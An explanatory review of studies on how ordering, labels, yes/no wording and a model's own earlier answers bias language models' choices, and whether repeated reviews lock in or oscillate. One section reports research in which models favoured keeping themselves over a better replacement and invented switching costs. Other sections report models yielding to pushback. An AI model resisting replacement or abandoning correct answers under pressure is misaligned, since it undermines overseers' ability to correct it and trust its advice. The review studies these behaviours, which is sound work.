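Swapping the order of the options does not remove a bias that moves with the option, such as a preference for its label. Suppose a model gives a bonus of 2 to the first place and a bonus of 1 to whatever is labeled "proposed", and the current option is better by 0.5. When the proposal comes first, it leads by 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. When it comes second, it trails by 1.5. The proposal's average lead is 0.5, so a tool that averages the scores accepts the worse option. In the next round the labels are reversed,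 so the better option is now the proposal and its average lead is 1.5. The tool switches back, and the two-cycle continues even though averaging has removed the effect of position.

A tool that compares verdicts instead of scores would do better here. The two verdicts conflict in every round, so a tool that keeps the current option when they conflict never switches. But this works only because the positional bias is strong enough to outweigh the label bias. If the label's bonus were above 2.5, the proposal would win in both orders, and the tool would record a consistent preference each time it switched.

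### Bias or indifference?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot indicate that the options are equally good, so it might pick the first by convention, as a person might take the nearer of two identical cups. On this view, an order flip is a sign of indifference, and it is unfair to call it a bias.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values that language models express, illustrates this with GPT-4o's choices between a car and money. When the amount was 3,000 dollars, the model answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders at 10,000 dollars and the car in both orders at 1,000 dollars. Because its choices followed the options at those amounts, its answer of "A" at 3,000 dollars may just mean that it had no strong preference.

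Buchanan and Foster tested this more systematically by showing seven models pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk. When one investment was better on both counts, position determined the choice in none of 1,260 comparisons. When a higher return came with a higher risk, position determined the choice in 14% of comparisons. When the two investments were matched to be equally attractive to the model, the figure was 42%. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) finds a similar pattern with longer lists. Reordering a list mostly moves the choice among the few options the model already ranks highest, and does so more often when the model is less certain.

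These results show that position matters most when options are close, but the options aren't necessarily equal whenever position determines the answer. Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders for 3,000 dollars and also for 3,500. If it prefers 3,500 dollars to 3,000, it can't be exactly indifferent between the car and both amounts, so position would be overriding a real preference for at least one of them. *Utility Engineering*'s example has only three amounts, so the range in which position determines the answer could be narrow or nearly 9,000 dollars wide.

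At temperature zero, a model that always takes the first option makes two colours look exactly tied, which can hide a preference. To look for such hidden preferences, Yin and colleagues asked about each pair 600 times at temperature 1, half in each order. One option came out ahead by a statistically significant margin in eight of twelve pairs of colours and five of twelve pairs of CVs. They call such a preference *fragile* because it exists but the order of the options can reverse it.

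The margins were mostly small. For instance, GPT-4o-mini chose a gentle coral over a buttercream yellow in 56% of trials. However, it chose whichever color was listed first in 89% of trials for that pair, and a bias that strong shrinks the margin. In the logistic model, the same preference without the bias would give the coral about 66%, which is a modest lead but hard to describe as indifference.

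Tests that allow a neutral answer also give some evidence against the indifference reading. The models in Mazur's test could decline to choose, but GPT-5.4 still flipped in two thirds of the pairs it decided. Nikolaev's scale included indifference, but the models rarely chose it, even though their answers were often incoherent. If flips only expressed a tie, models should answer "no preference" when that answer is available. But they may avoid the neutral answer because they are trained to give definite ones, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

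In the bonus model, a bonus of any size decides an exact tie, so the two readings differ only in how large a value gap the bonus can override. Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that, for those models, it can override some trade-offs but never a clear advantage. Nobody has measured the value gaps between the stories for GPT-5.4, and two light edits of one story may well be close to a tie.

A model that considers two options equally good can reasonably pick either, but it has no reason to keep switching between them when the choice is repeated. If `var` and the written-out type are equally good, choosing whichever is listed first does no harm as long as the order stays the same. If the tool swaps the order after every accepted change, the same rule can make the model edit the line in every round.

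In these swapped-order tests, a model's pick never determines what the model sees next, so the tests can measure the size of a positional bias but cannot detect a reversal.

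## Tests that label an option as current, new or proposed

A tester who wants to predict whether a model will undo its own choices needs to know how it responds when one option is already in place and the other would replace it. The most direct test uses the same two options and swaps which one is current. In one prompt, the tester tells the model that the file contains the written-out type and asks whether to replace it with `var`. In a separate prompt, the tester says that the file contains `var` and asks whether to replace it with the written-out type.

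If the model accepts both replacements, it should alternate between the two versions in repeated use. If it rejects both, it should keep whichever version it starts with. If it accepts only one, it should end up with the same version from either starting point, which is consistent even if that version is the worse one. Two short calls are therefore enough to predict the model's repeated choices, provided that the prompts copy the real tool's wording and layout and the model carries nothing over between rounds.

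Random answers can look like a bias for or against change. A model that answers at random says yes to switching in both directions on a quarter of the pairs and no in both directions on another quarter. A real bias toward change produces many more double yeses than double noes, so the tester needs to count both over many pairs.

### Leaning toward "yes" or "no"

A model may also favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. A model that always answers "no" keeps the current version in every round if asked whether to replace it, but switches in every round if asked whether to keep it.

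| Question in every round | Model that always answers "no" | Model that always answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the current version? | lock-in | two-cycle |
| Keep the current version? | two-cycle | lock-in |

A weaker lean has these effects only when the options are close in value. Let c be the change bias and y the bonus for answering "yes". When the question is "replace?", a "yes" means moving, so the proposal's net bonus is c + y. When the question is "keep?", a "yes" means staying, so the net bonus is c − y. The average of the two is c, and half their difference is y. Suppose a tester measures −1 with "replace?" and +2 with "keep?". Then c is 0.5 and y is −1.5, so the model mildly favours change and strongly favours "no". If the tester had used only "replace?", they would have reported a status quo bias.

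People tend to agree with survey statements whatever they believe. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency on nine legal text classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five wordings. For a contract clause, for example, the model was asked in the neutral wording to answer "valid" or "void". In the other four, it was asked whether the clause was valid, whether it agreed that the clause was valid (once with "do you agree" and once with "don't you agree"), and whether it disagreed.

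In English, all five models rejected the named option more often when asked a plain yes-or-no question than in the neutral wording. GPT-4o chose the second option for 1,265 of 3,394 questions in the neutral wording and gave the equivalent answer, "no", to 2,145 of the yes-or-no questions, an increase of 70%. For the other models, the increase ranged from 31% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 203% (Mistral Small 24B). Asking whether the model agreed had a similar effect, with increases of 29% to 187%. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, for instance, the yes-or-no question raised the number of rejections by 220% for Mistral and lowered it by 24% for GPT-4o.

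Braun concludes that in English, models lean toward "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The evidence for the case where "no" signals agreement comes from the "disagree" questions. Four of the five models answered "no" to these 6% to 292% more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral wording, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 83% less often.

That comparison seems to use the wrong baseline. Answering "no" to "do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing the first option, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with how often the model chose the first option in the neutral wording. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times in the neutral wording but answered "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option. A consistent model would also answer "yes" to exactly one question in each "agree"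 and "disagree" pair, so half of its answers would be "yes". Four of the models answered "yes" 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time.

A tendency to reject whatever the question proposes therefore explains Braun's counts better than a tendency to favour the word "no". Some of the rejections were also correct, because the models had chosen the first option too often under the neutral wording.

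A tendency to say "no" and a tendency to reject suggestions both predict that an agent asked about changes will stick with one option under "replace?" and alternate under "keep?". The predictions differ for a negative question such as "Do you disagree that we should move to `var`?" A model that favours the word "no" would let every change through, while one that rejects the suggested move would answer "yes" and block it.

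Newer models differ more from one another. Huang put moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials, asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". A consistent model would again answer "yes" half the time. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" only about 5% of the time when "yes" was printed first and about 25% when "no" was printed first. Turning reasoning on removed most of this lean toward "no". Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly the other way, answering "yes" about 54% to 56% of the time. If these leanings carried over to code, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5 could move a team's reviewer from lock-in to occasional alternation, even with the same prompt.

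The answer format also affects the model's lean. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no lean when it answered "yes" or "no", but it chose the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time when neutral labels such as A and B stood for the two verdicts. A tool that offers "A: approve the change" and "B: reject the change" might therefore cause a two-cycle that a yes-or-no question would avoid.

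As in the bonus model, these leanings were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it strongly favored one side. Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had a second model record it. The answers were clear in 97.5% of cases, and two different recording models agreed on 99.3% of them. A code reviewer could similarly write out the line it wants in the file. That would remove any pull toward "yes" or "no", but a change bias could remain because the prompt still shows which version is current.

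### Answers labelled as new or old

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether a label alone can make a text look better. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. In the prompt, they told the models that one text in each pair was written recently, in 2025, and the other a long time ago, in 1950. They then swapped the dates but kept the texts in the same positions.

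| Judge and texts | Chose the first text when it was "new" | Chose the first text when it was "old" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

All four shifts favour the text with the recent date. When GPT-4o judged the explanations, it must have picked whichever text had the recent date in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. The models' stated reasons included qualities such as clarity and completeness but never the dates, so reading a reviewer's comments would probably not reveal this bias.

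A date is only a partial substitute for the label "proposed", mainly because a date stays with the text. If one version of a line dates from March and the other from June, a model that favours the newer one settles on the June version. The label "proposed", by contrast, moves to the other version each time the model accepts a change. A model that favours newer text would alternate only if the tool described every proposal as new, even a version the model had just replaced.

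Dates can also be relevant to the choice. An explanation from 1950 may be out of date, which could be why the shifts were larger for explanations than for stories. Salant and Rubinstein would not count a relevant date as a frame. Neither text was already in use, so choosing the new one did not replace anything.

GPT-4o took part in both this experiment and Braun's, so the two effects can be roughly compared. On the logistic scale, Braun's yes-or-no wording moved the model about 1.06 against the option it named, pooled over all the questions. The label "new" moved it about 0.63 toward an explanation. If the two effects simply added, the question "Should we replace the old version with the new one?" would put the new version at a net disadvantage of about 0.4, a mild status quo bias. Asking "Should we keep the old version?" would reverse the first effect and give the new version an advantage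 of about 1.7, enough to produce a two-cycle, with the model switching back and forth, whenever the gap between the versions is smaller than that. Figures from such different tasks can't give an accurate forecast for code, but they suggest how much could depend on the wording.

### A model asked about its own replacement

In the largest experiment to exchange roles, the model being tested was itself one of the options. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, told a model that it was the AI system in use at a company. They gave it its own test scores and those of a possible replacement, and asked whether the company should switch. They then gave the same model the same scores but told it that it was the replacement. The replacement always had the higher average, by up to 5 percentage points. The experiment covered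 23 models and 1,000 scenarios.

The main measure, the self-preservation rate, is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one and installing the new system when it played the new one. The rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for grok-4-fast without reasoning, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random answers would produce a rate of 25%, and would favour the other system in both roles equally often. The researchers report all four outcomes for some of the models.

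| Model | Keeps the old system in both roles | Installs the new one in both roles | Favours itself in both roles | Favours the other system in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 4.2% | 19.1% | 75.9% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

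The opposite pattern hardly ever occurred in the first four models, so chance can't explain the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a low self-preservation rate, but its recommendation still depended on its role in more than a quarter of scenarios, usually to its own disadvantage.

Migliarini and colleagues used 55 closing questions, including both "should they switch?" and "should they keep it?" versions, so a lean toward "yes" or "no" would largely cancel out. They also used a regression to compare the effect of the role with that of the scores. For gpt-oss-20b, changing the role moved the log-odds of the decision by 3.40, while one unit of the scaled performance gap moved them by 0.61.

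The researchers also asked the models to judge the same scores as a neutral outsider. Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with its neutral verdict in about 87% of scenarios when it played the replacement, but in only about 32% when it played the system in use. Its inconsistency came mostly from resisting replacement. When the models played the system in use, they often gave reasons that weren't in the prompt, such as integration costs, but they dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. Even when the prompt described the system in use as a security risk, six models had self-preservation rates between 31% and 78%.

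Reasoning reduced the effect. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 85.6% with reasoning off and 41.6% with it on. The bias was strongest when the scores were close, as the bonus model predicts.

However, unlike the test with `var`, this experiment changes the model's identity, while the worse system is always in place and the better one is always the proposal. It doesn't test whether the model would go back to the worse system once the better one was running, so the results can't reveal a two-cycle. They also don't imply lock-in in general. A program that cast the model as the current system in every round would encourage it to keep what it had. But the model could alternate if the program always cast it as the challenger and it still preferred itself when the challenger was the worse system.

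Some of the effect may come from role-play. One prompt instructs the model to speak as the system described, which might lead it to argue for that system as a spokesperson would for a product. Telling Qwen3-30B-Instruct to put the company's utility above its own interests lowered the rate from 76.6% to 48.3%. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered it to 67.9%. A choice between `var` and the written-out type doesn't involve loyalty to a role, because neither option is the model.

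When the trials used real product names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro also favored its own developer's model. It accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger in 51% to 100% of trials, including GPT-5, which scored lower than it did on a test of graduate-level science. A change bias would lead a model to accept a worse option, but so would excessive deference about its own future.

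The neutral outsider role is probably a better guide to ordinary choices. Models in that role often kept the old system when the new one was only slightly better. This could be a status quo bias or a sensible allowance for the cost of switching. Stating in the prompt that switching is free would help separate the two explanations. Making the better system the current one would not, since under either explanation the model would be expected to keep it.

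### Ordinary choices

An experimenter can exchange the roles of ordinary goods by asking for the lowest price at which the model would sell something it owns, then the highest price it would pay for the same thing if it did not own it. People usually ask for more than they would pay, as with Loewenstein and Adler's mugs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that, under emotionally neutral wording, every model tested gave a lower selling price than buying price.

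Taken literally, a selling price below the buying price leads to a two-cycle. Suppose a model would sell a mug for 4 dollars and buy one for 5. A trader could repeatedly buy the mug for 4 and sell it back for 5, gaining a dollar each time, while the model alternated between having a mug and having none. Human prices point to lock-in, because a person who asks for 6 dollars and would pay only 4 will neither sell nor buy at 5.

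However, the models' answers may not reflect how they would trade. A model might name a low selling price to make a sale more likely, which is the kind of misunderstanding that Plott and Zeiler suspected in people. Some of the models tested are also small, such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo 3 7B.

Evidence of a tendency toward change also comes from a group task. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared models with people over repeated rounds. Human groups, especially large ones, changed their answers less over time. The models often began by changing their answers in nearly every round and generally finished with a much higher switching rate than people. Further training could reduce this rate. But a high switching rate is weaker evidence of a two-cycle here than it would be with two fixed options, because players have to respond to one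 another and a changed answer need not be a return to an earlier one.

These two results conflict with the resistance to replacement that most models showed when they played the role of the system in use, possibly because attachment depends on whose option it is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that saw an earlier answer attributed to another model chose a different answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the earlier answer was hidden, so having an answer already in place created no measurable attachment to it.

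Tests of status quo bias can show a model either favoring or avoiding the default option. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) describes one in which a model chooses among four student applicants, with student A as the default. The score is how often the model picks A, minus the average for the other three. Making each student the default in turn would keep a preference for the letter A from adding to the score. In the paper's example, the default applicant has also worked with the decision-maker before, which may be a good reason to choose that applicant.

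*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes status quo bias among 30 judgment biases. The researchers asked three models to estimate likelihoods with and without a detail meant to trigger a bias. Adding the detail lowered the average estimate by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. Those averages also cover anchoring, sunk costs and many other biases, so they can't show whether the models favoured the status quo or change.

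Telling the models to consider only the objective facts made their judgments slightly less accurate overall. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on questions about framing but fell by 21 points on questions about immediate and delayed rewards. Status quo bias was not among the five biases that improved most or the five that worsened most, so the effect on it was between a gain of 4.5 points and a loss of 11.6. A team that hopes to stop a reviewer's back-and-forth edits by telling it to be objective should therefore test the instruction in both roles first.

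## Tests in which a model sees its own earlier answer

In a continuing sequence of choices, the model has usually chosen the current option itself, although the prompt may not say so, whereas in other tests the tester simply labels an option as current. An experimenter can test whether having made the choice matters by asking a model a question, then asking it again with its first answer either left in the conversation or removed.

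### The first answer shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. In the second turn, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They also presented advice from a fictitious second language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was itself replaced by "xx". Gemma could then keep or change its answer. The researchers tested 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

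Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. The kind of advice made a large difference.

| Advice | Changed, first answer hidden | Changed, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | close to 0% | 0% |

The 12% is derived from the overall average. The row without advice gives the cleanest comparison because the two cases differ only in whether Gemma can see its earlier answer. Psychologists call the tendency to stand by one's own choice a *choice-supportive bias*. It is a status quo bias in which the current option is one's own earlier choice. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

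To check whether Gemma was just copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer, so it was reading the question again. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over all kinds of advice. In another version, they invented the cities and listed 400 latitudes in the prompt, which made the facts as visible as the earlier answer. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was shown (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

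The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related effect in six newer open-weight models. These models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user.

Recent commercial models also stick to answers presented as their own. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven of them repeatedly judge short moral stories to find each model's usual verdict. They then planted the unusual verdict as the model's earlier answer and asked again without objecting to it. When the planted answer was a bare verdict, the models returned to their usual verdict 53% as often as they gave it when asked afresh. When it included a written justification, they did so about 40%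 as often.

### Opposing advice counts for too much

Changing an answer on good advice is sensible, so Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence with the result of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The probability that the answer is right falls to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so the model should keep it. When the first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example, a shift that large would lower the model's confidence from 80% to 37%, and it would switch. When the advice agreed, the ratio was only about 1.1.

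By the same rule, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time when its confidence was below 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60% and 96% for one with 70%. In the logistic model, this is equivalent to a bonus for the adviser's option of about 1.2, 2.0 and 2.3 beyond what the advice justified. An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information, so its entire effect comes from the mention of the other option.

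Three other models also changed an earlier answer less often when they could see it. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, the two of these whose confidence the researchers could measure, also gave too much weight to opposing advice.

| Model | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer shown | Weight of opposing advice (1 = Bayes' rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
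| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | no confidence data |

Without advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden but only 0.7% of the time when it was shown, so it has a strong choice-supportive bias. Opposing advice almost completely overrode this bias. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, could not use the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%).

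### What this suggests about loops

These experiments end after the second turn, so any conclusion about longer sequences is an inference. A model that sees its last choice, identified as its own, and receives no objection will probably keep it. Gemma never changed its answer in that situation, and GPT-4o hardly ever did. This lock-in applies to wrong answers as well as right ones.

A code reviewer that finds `var` in a file lacks this protection, because nothing in the file shows that the reviewer put it there. The closest test attributed the answer to another model, and the bias toward keeping the answer disappeared. A model without that bias would not necessarily switch back and forth, since a model with no bias at all would settle on the better option, apart from chance. But if the model has a bias toward change, nothing would offset it.

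An opponent who always argues against the current answer could create the change bias. This might be a second model instructed to find fault, or a user who objects to everything. If GPT-4o switched 83.8% of the time in every round, it would have about a 17% chance of switching ten times in a row. In a conversation, however, GPT-4o's context would include the opponent's earlier arguments against the answer it now recommends, and GPT-4o might stop following its advice. A reviewer that starts each round with a fresh prompt has no record of these reversals.

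These averages also include advice from advisers said to be right 90% or 100% of the time, which a model should usually follow. The rate for an opponent with no special authority would be lower.

### Giving way once and going back

Longer conversations could test these inferences, but many experiments on pushback stop after one challenge. The best known is the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, in which Philippe Laban and colleagues had models answer a question and then asked something like "Are you sure?". Accuracy fell by 5% to 25%, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026). *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol as a single follow-up challenge, so the experiment could not show a model changing its answer and then changing it back.

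Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, came closer to what is needed. They put 700 multiple-choice questions to nine reasoning models and challenged every correct answer eight times in a row. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to insults and claims of expertise. They sorted the runs by how the answers changed between right and wrong. Every run began with a right answer, so a model that switched back to the right answer had returned to its first one.

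| Model | Runs | Never changed | Left once and came back | Left and stayed wrong | Left, came back, left again | Oscillated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 317 | 175 | 32 | 46 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 383 | 121 | 45 | 35 | 59 |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 501 | 66 | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 545 | 24 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| All nine models | 5,595 | 4,487 | 609 | 130 | 130 | 239 |

Models usually abandoned their first answer only temporarily. Of the 1,108 runs in which the answer changed at least once, 55% returned to the first answer and stayed there, and only 12% left it for good. A test that stopped at the first change would have counted all these runs the same way.

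About 22% of the runs with a change were classed as oscillating. That is 4% of all runs, compared with 14% of all runs for Claude 4.5. This is the best evidence in these studies of repeated switching under challenge, but it is far from showing a two-cycle, in which a model strictly alternates between two answers. A run counted as oscillating if it moved between right and wrong at least three times, whereas strict alternation would need eight moves. The boundary with the previous column is unclear, because leaving, coming back and leaving again also takes three moves. With four options per question, a model could also have given a different wrong answer each time it left the right one.

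The order of the challenges may also have caused some of the switching. Li and colleagues shuffled the eight challenges, two of which recommended a particular wrong answer. A model might accept that answer, then return to the right one when the next message was only "Think again". Such changes would result from the order of the challenges and would give little evidence of how the model responds to its own last choice.

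Repeating "You are wrong" better imitates an opponent who always objects, since it contradicts whatever the model has just said. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, tested this message, "Think again" and "Are you sure?" for up to nine turns. With "You are wrong", GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 31.5% to a low of 19.1%. When they repeated 500 questions to another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, without any challenge, accuracy changed by at most 2.8%, so repetition alone had little effect.

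Accuracy also rose and fell between turns, and He and colleagues suggest that the models were oscillating on questions they were unsure of. Their averages limit how common this could have been in stronger models. In a version that also reworded the question each time, GPT-4o started at 89.5% accuracy and never fell below 84.1%. It therefore got at most about 16% of the questions wrong in the second turn, so no more than that share could have started right and then alternated.

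### One-sided opponents

Other long tests use an opponent who keeps arguing for the same side. In *SPINE*, a language model plays a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted or failed to correct 25% of the false assumptions in its test questions within five turns and 65% within 25 turns. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 42% and 74%. Each run stops as soon as the model gives in, so it cannot show whether the model would later return to its earlier position.

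Tang and colleagues did find a hint that some models might return to their original answer if the pressure stopped. Where they could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model gave way. In those turns the model may have yielded to the user without being persuaded, so a later user without the same views might get the original answer, a reversal caused by the change of user.

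*Jagged Judges* tested nine models that grade other models' output, over ten turns. The challenges always supported the opposite of a judge's first verdict, even after the judge had switched to it. Repeating one mild challenge had almost no effect after the second turn, and the judges kept about 80% of their first verdicts. An opponent that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies reduced this to about 50% by the tenth turn. Such results can show that persistent argument makes a model more likely to abandon its first verdict. An opponent that changed sides each time the model switched might find it easier or harder to change the verdict a second time.

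What the challenger says also matters. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested separately the effects of saying that an answer is wrong and of supplying another answer. Among 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, repeating the question up to turn five corrected only two. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Saying only "I think that's wrong" led the model to change right answers, but not toward any particular alternative. The questions had many possible answers, though. When there are only two options, an objection to one points to the other even if nobody names it.

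Huang and Zhang found that the models most influenced by a contrary opinion were not the ones most influenced by a challenge that suggested no other answer. A fairly confident opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by 5. The increases for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13 and 22 points. So a team can't use an "Are you sure?" test to predict how its reviewer model will respond to a tool that proposes a specific replacement.

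Both kinds of pressure had the most effect on close questions, as the bonus model predicts. The contrary opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its own verdicts were most evenly divided. *Who Flips?* (2026) similarly found that models were more likely to abandon first answers that contained more hedging. A model's average resistance to pushback may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior on a choice such as `var` or the written-out type, where neither option has a strong case.

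### Revising without an opponent

A model can also review its own answers without anyone disputing them. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, asked six models to review their previous answers for up to five rounds. They asked the same questions in two formats, one with a fixed list of options and one in which the model wrote its own answer. Some questions asked whom a pronoun referred to, and others invited common misconceptions.

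In the multiple-choice format, right answers stayed right and most wrong first answers stayed wrong. Rahmani and colleagues call this "logit inertia" (a logit is the score a model gives an option before the scores become probabilities). In free text, the models switched between right and wrong more often. They corrected many errors in the first round or two, but in later rounds they increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones as the text drifted away from the question.

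The multiple-choice result points to lock-in, as does Gemma's behaviour when its answer is displayed and it receives no opposing advice. The free-text result is harder to interpret as a bias for or against change, because a model that writes a new answer can produce one that matches neither of its previous two. Its answers can therefore keep changing without returning to an earlier one. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of a model that corrects a mistake in the first round and introduces a different one in the third. Its accuracy ends where it started, but it has not gone back to its first answer. Free text does sometimes settle into alternating between two versions, as in the paraphrasing experiment by Wang and colleagues.

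Part of the difference between the formats may come from the grading. A program can check a letter exactly, but Rahmani and colleagues used language models to grade the free text, and inconsistent grading would make some unchanged answers look changed. They also counted only whether answers were right or wrong, which misses a switch from one wrong option to another. Most of the models tested were small (the smallest had 1.7 billion parameters), and none was a recent frontier model.

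A code review can use either format. "Should this line use `var` or the written-out type?" has two fixed answers, and a reviewer that sees its previous pick marked as its own would probably repeat it. "Suggest an improvement to this line" requests new text and also implies that something is wrong with the current version. The comparison by Rahmani and colleagues suggests that the second request makes a change more likely, though their experiment used the same instruction to review in both formats.

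### When a short test can predict a long run

A two-turn test measures how often a model switches away from its first answer. Predicting a longer sequence also requires knowing how often it switches away from the other answer, and the two rates can be very different. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) challenged models over several turns and found that initially wrong answers changed up to 50% of the time by the fourth turn, while initially right ones changed about 10% of the time. Since a model usually starts with the answer it prefers, a two-turn test mostly measures the less likely switch, from the preferred answer to the other one.

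Presenting each possible answer in turn as the model's own earlier answer shows how often the model abandons each one. Huang and Zhang did this with moral stories, planting the verdict a model rarely gives and adding a fairly confident opinion against it. The opinion raised the rate at which models returned to their usual verdict by 33 to 77 percentage points in nine of ten models. On arithmetic questions, the same kind of opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, largely because it redid the calculation. Against an opponent who always disagreed, such a model should tend to end up with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on most of the arithmetic questions and abandoned right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, so it is a better candidate for back-and-forth switching. Both predictions are extrapolated from tests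 that challenged the model only once.

A tester who has both rates can chain them as in the logistic model. He et al. did this with the states "right" and "wrong", estimating the two rates on 80% of the questions and using them to predict accuracy on the rest. After nine turns of "Think again", the forecast was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is good support for using a chain to predict average accuracy.

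It is much weaker support for predicting alternation. Suppose a model switches between right and wrong in every round on half the questions and never switches on the others, and that half of each group starts right. Pooled over all questions, the rates of switching from right to wrong and from wrong to right are both 50%. The chain correctly predicts 50% accuracy in every round, but it also predicts ten switches in a row on about 0.1% of questions, when the true figure is 50%.

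Real models probably differ this much between questions. When Gemma's earlier answer was hidden, its switching rate fell sharply once its confidence passed a threshold, so its average rate combined questions on which it nearly always switched with questions on which it hardly ever did. *Jagged Judges* suggests a similar pattern. If every mild challenge had independently overturned 20% of the remaining first verdicts, and no judge had gone back, only 11% of those verdicts would have survived ten turns. About 80% did. The likely explanation is that a fifth of the verdicts were easily overturned and changed at once, while the rest held. However, the share of judges holding the first verdict would also stay at 80% if, in each round, 20% of those holding it left and 80% of those who had left came back. A tester has to follow individual questions to distinguish these explanations.

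Chaining is therefore safest when the tester estimates the rates separately for each question, or for groups of questions on which the model is about equally confident. The challenge also has to relate to the model's current answer in the same way in every round. "You are wrong" meets this condition, but an argument for one fixed answer does not, because it stops being a challenge once the model accepts that answer.

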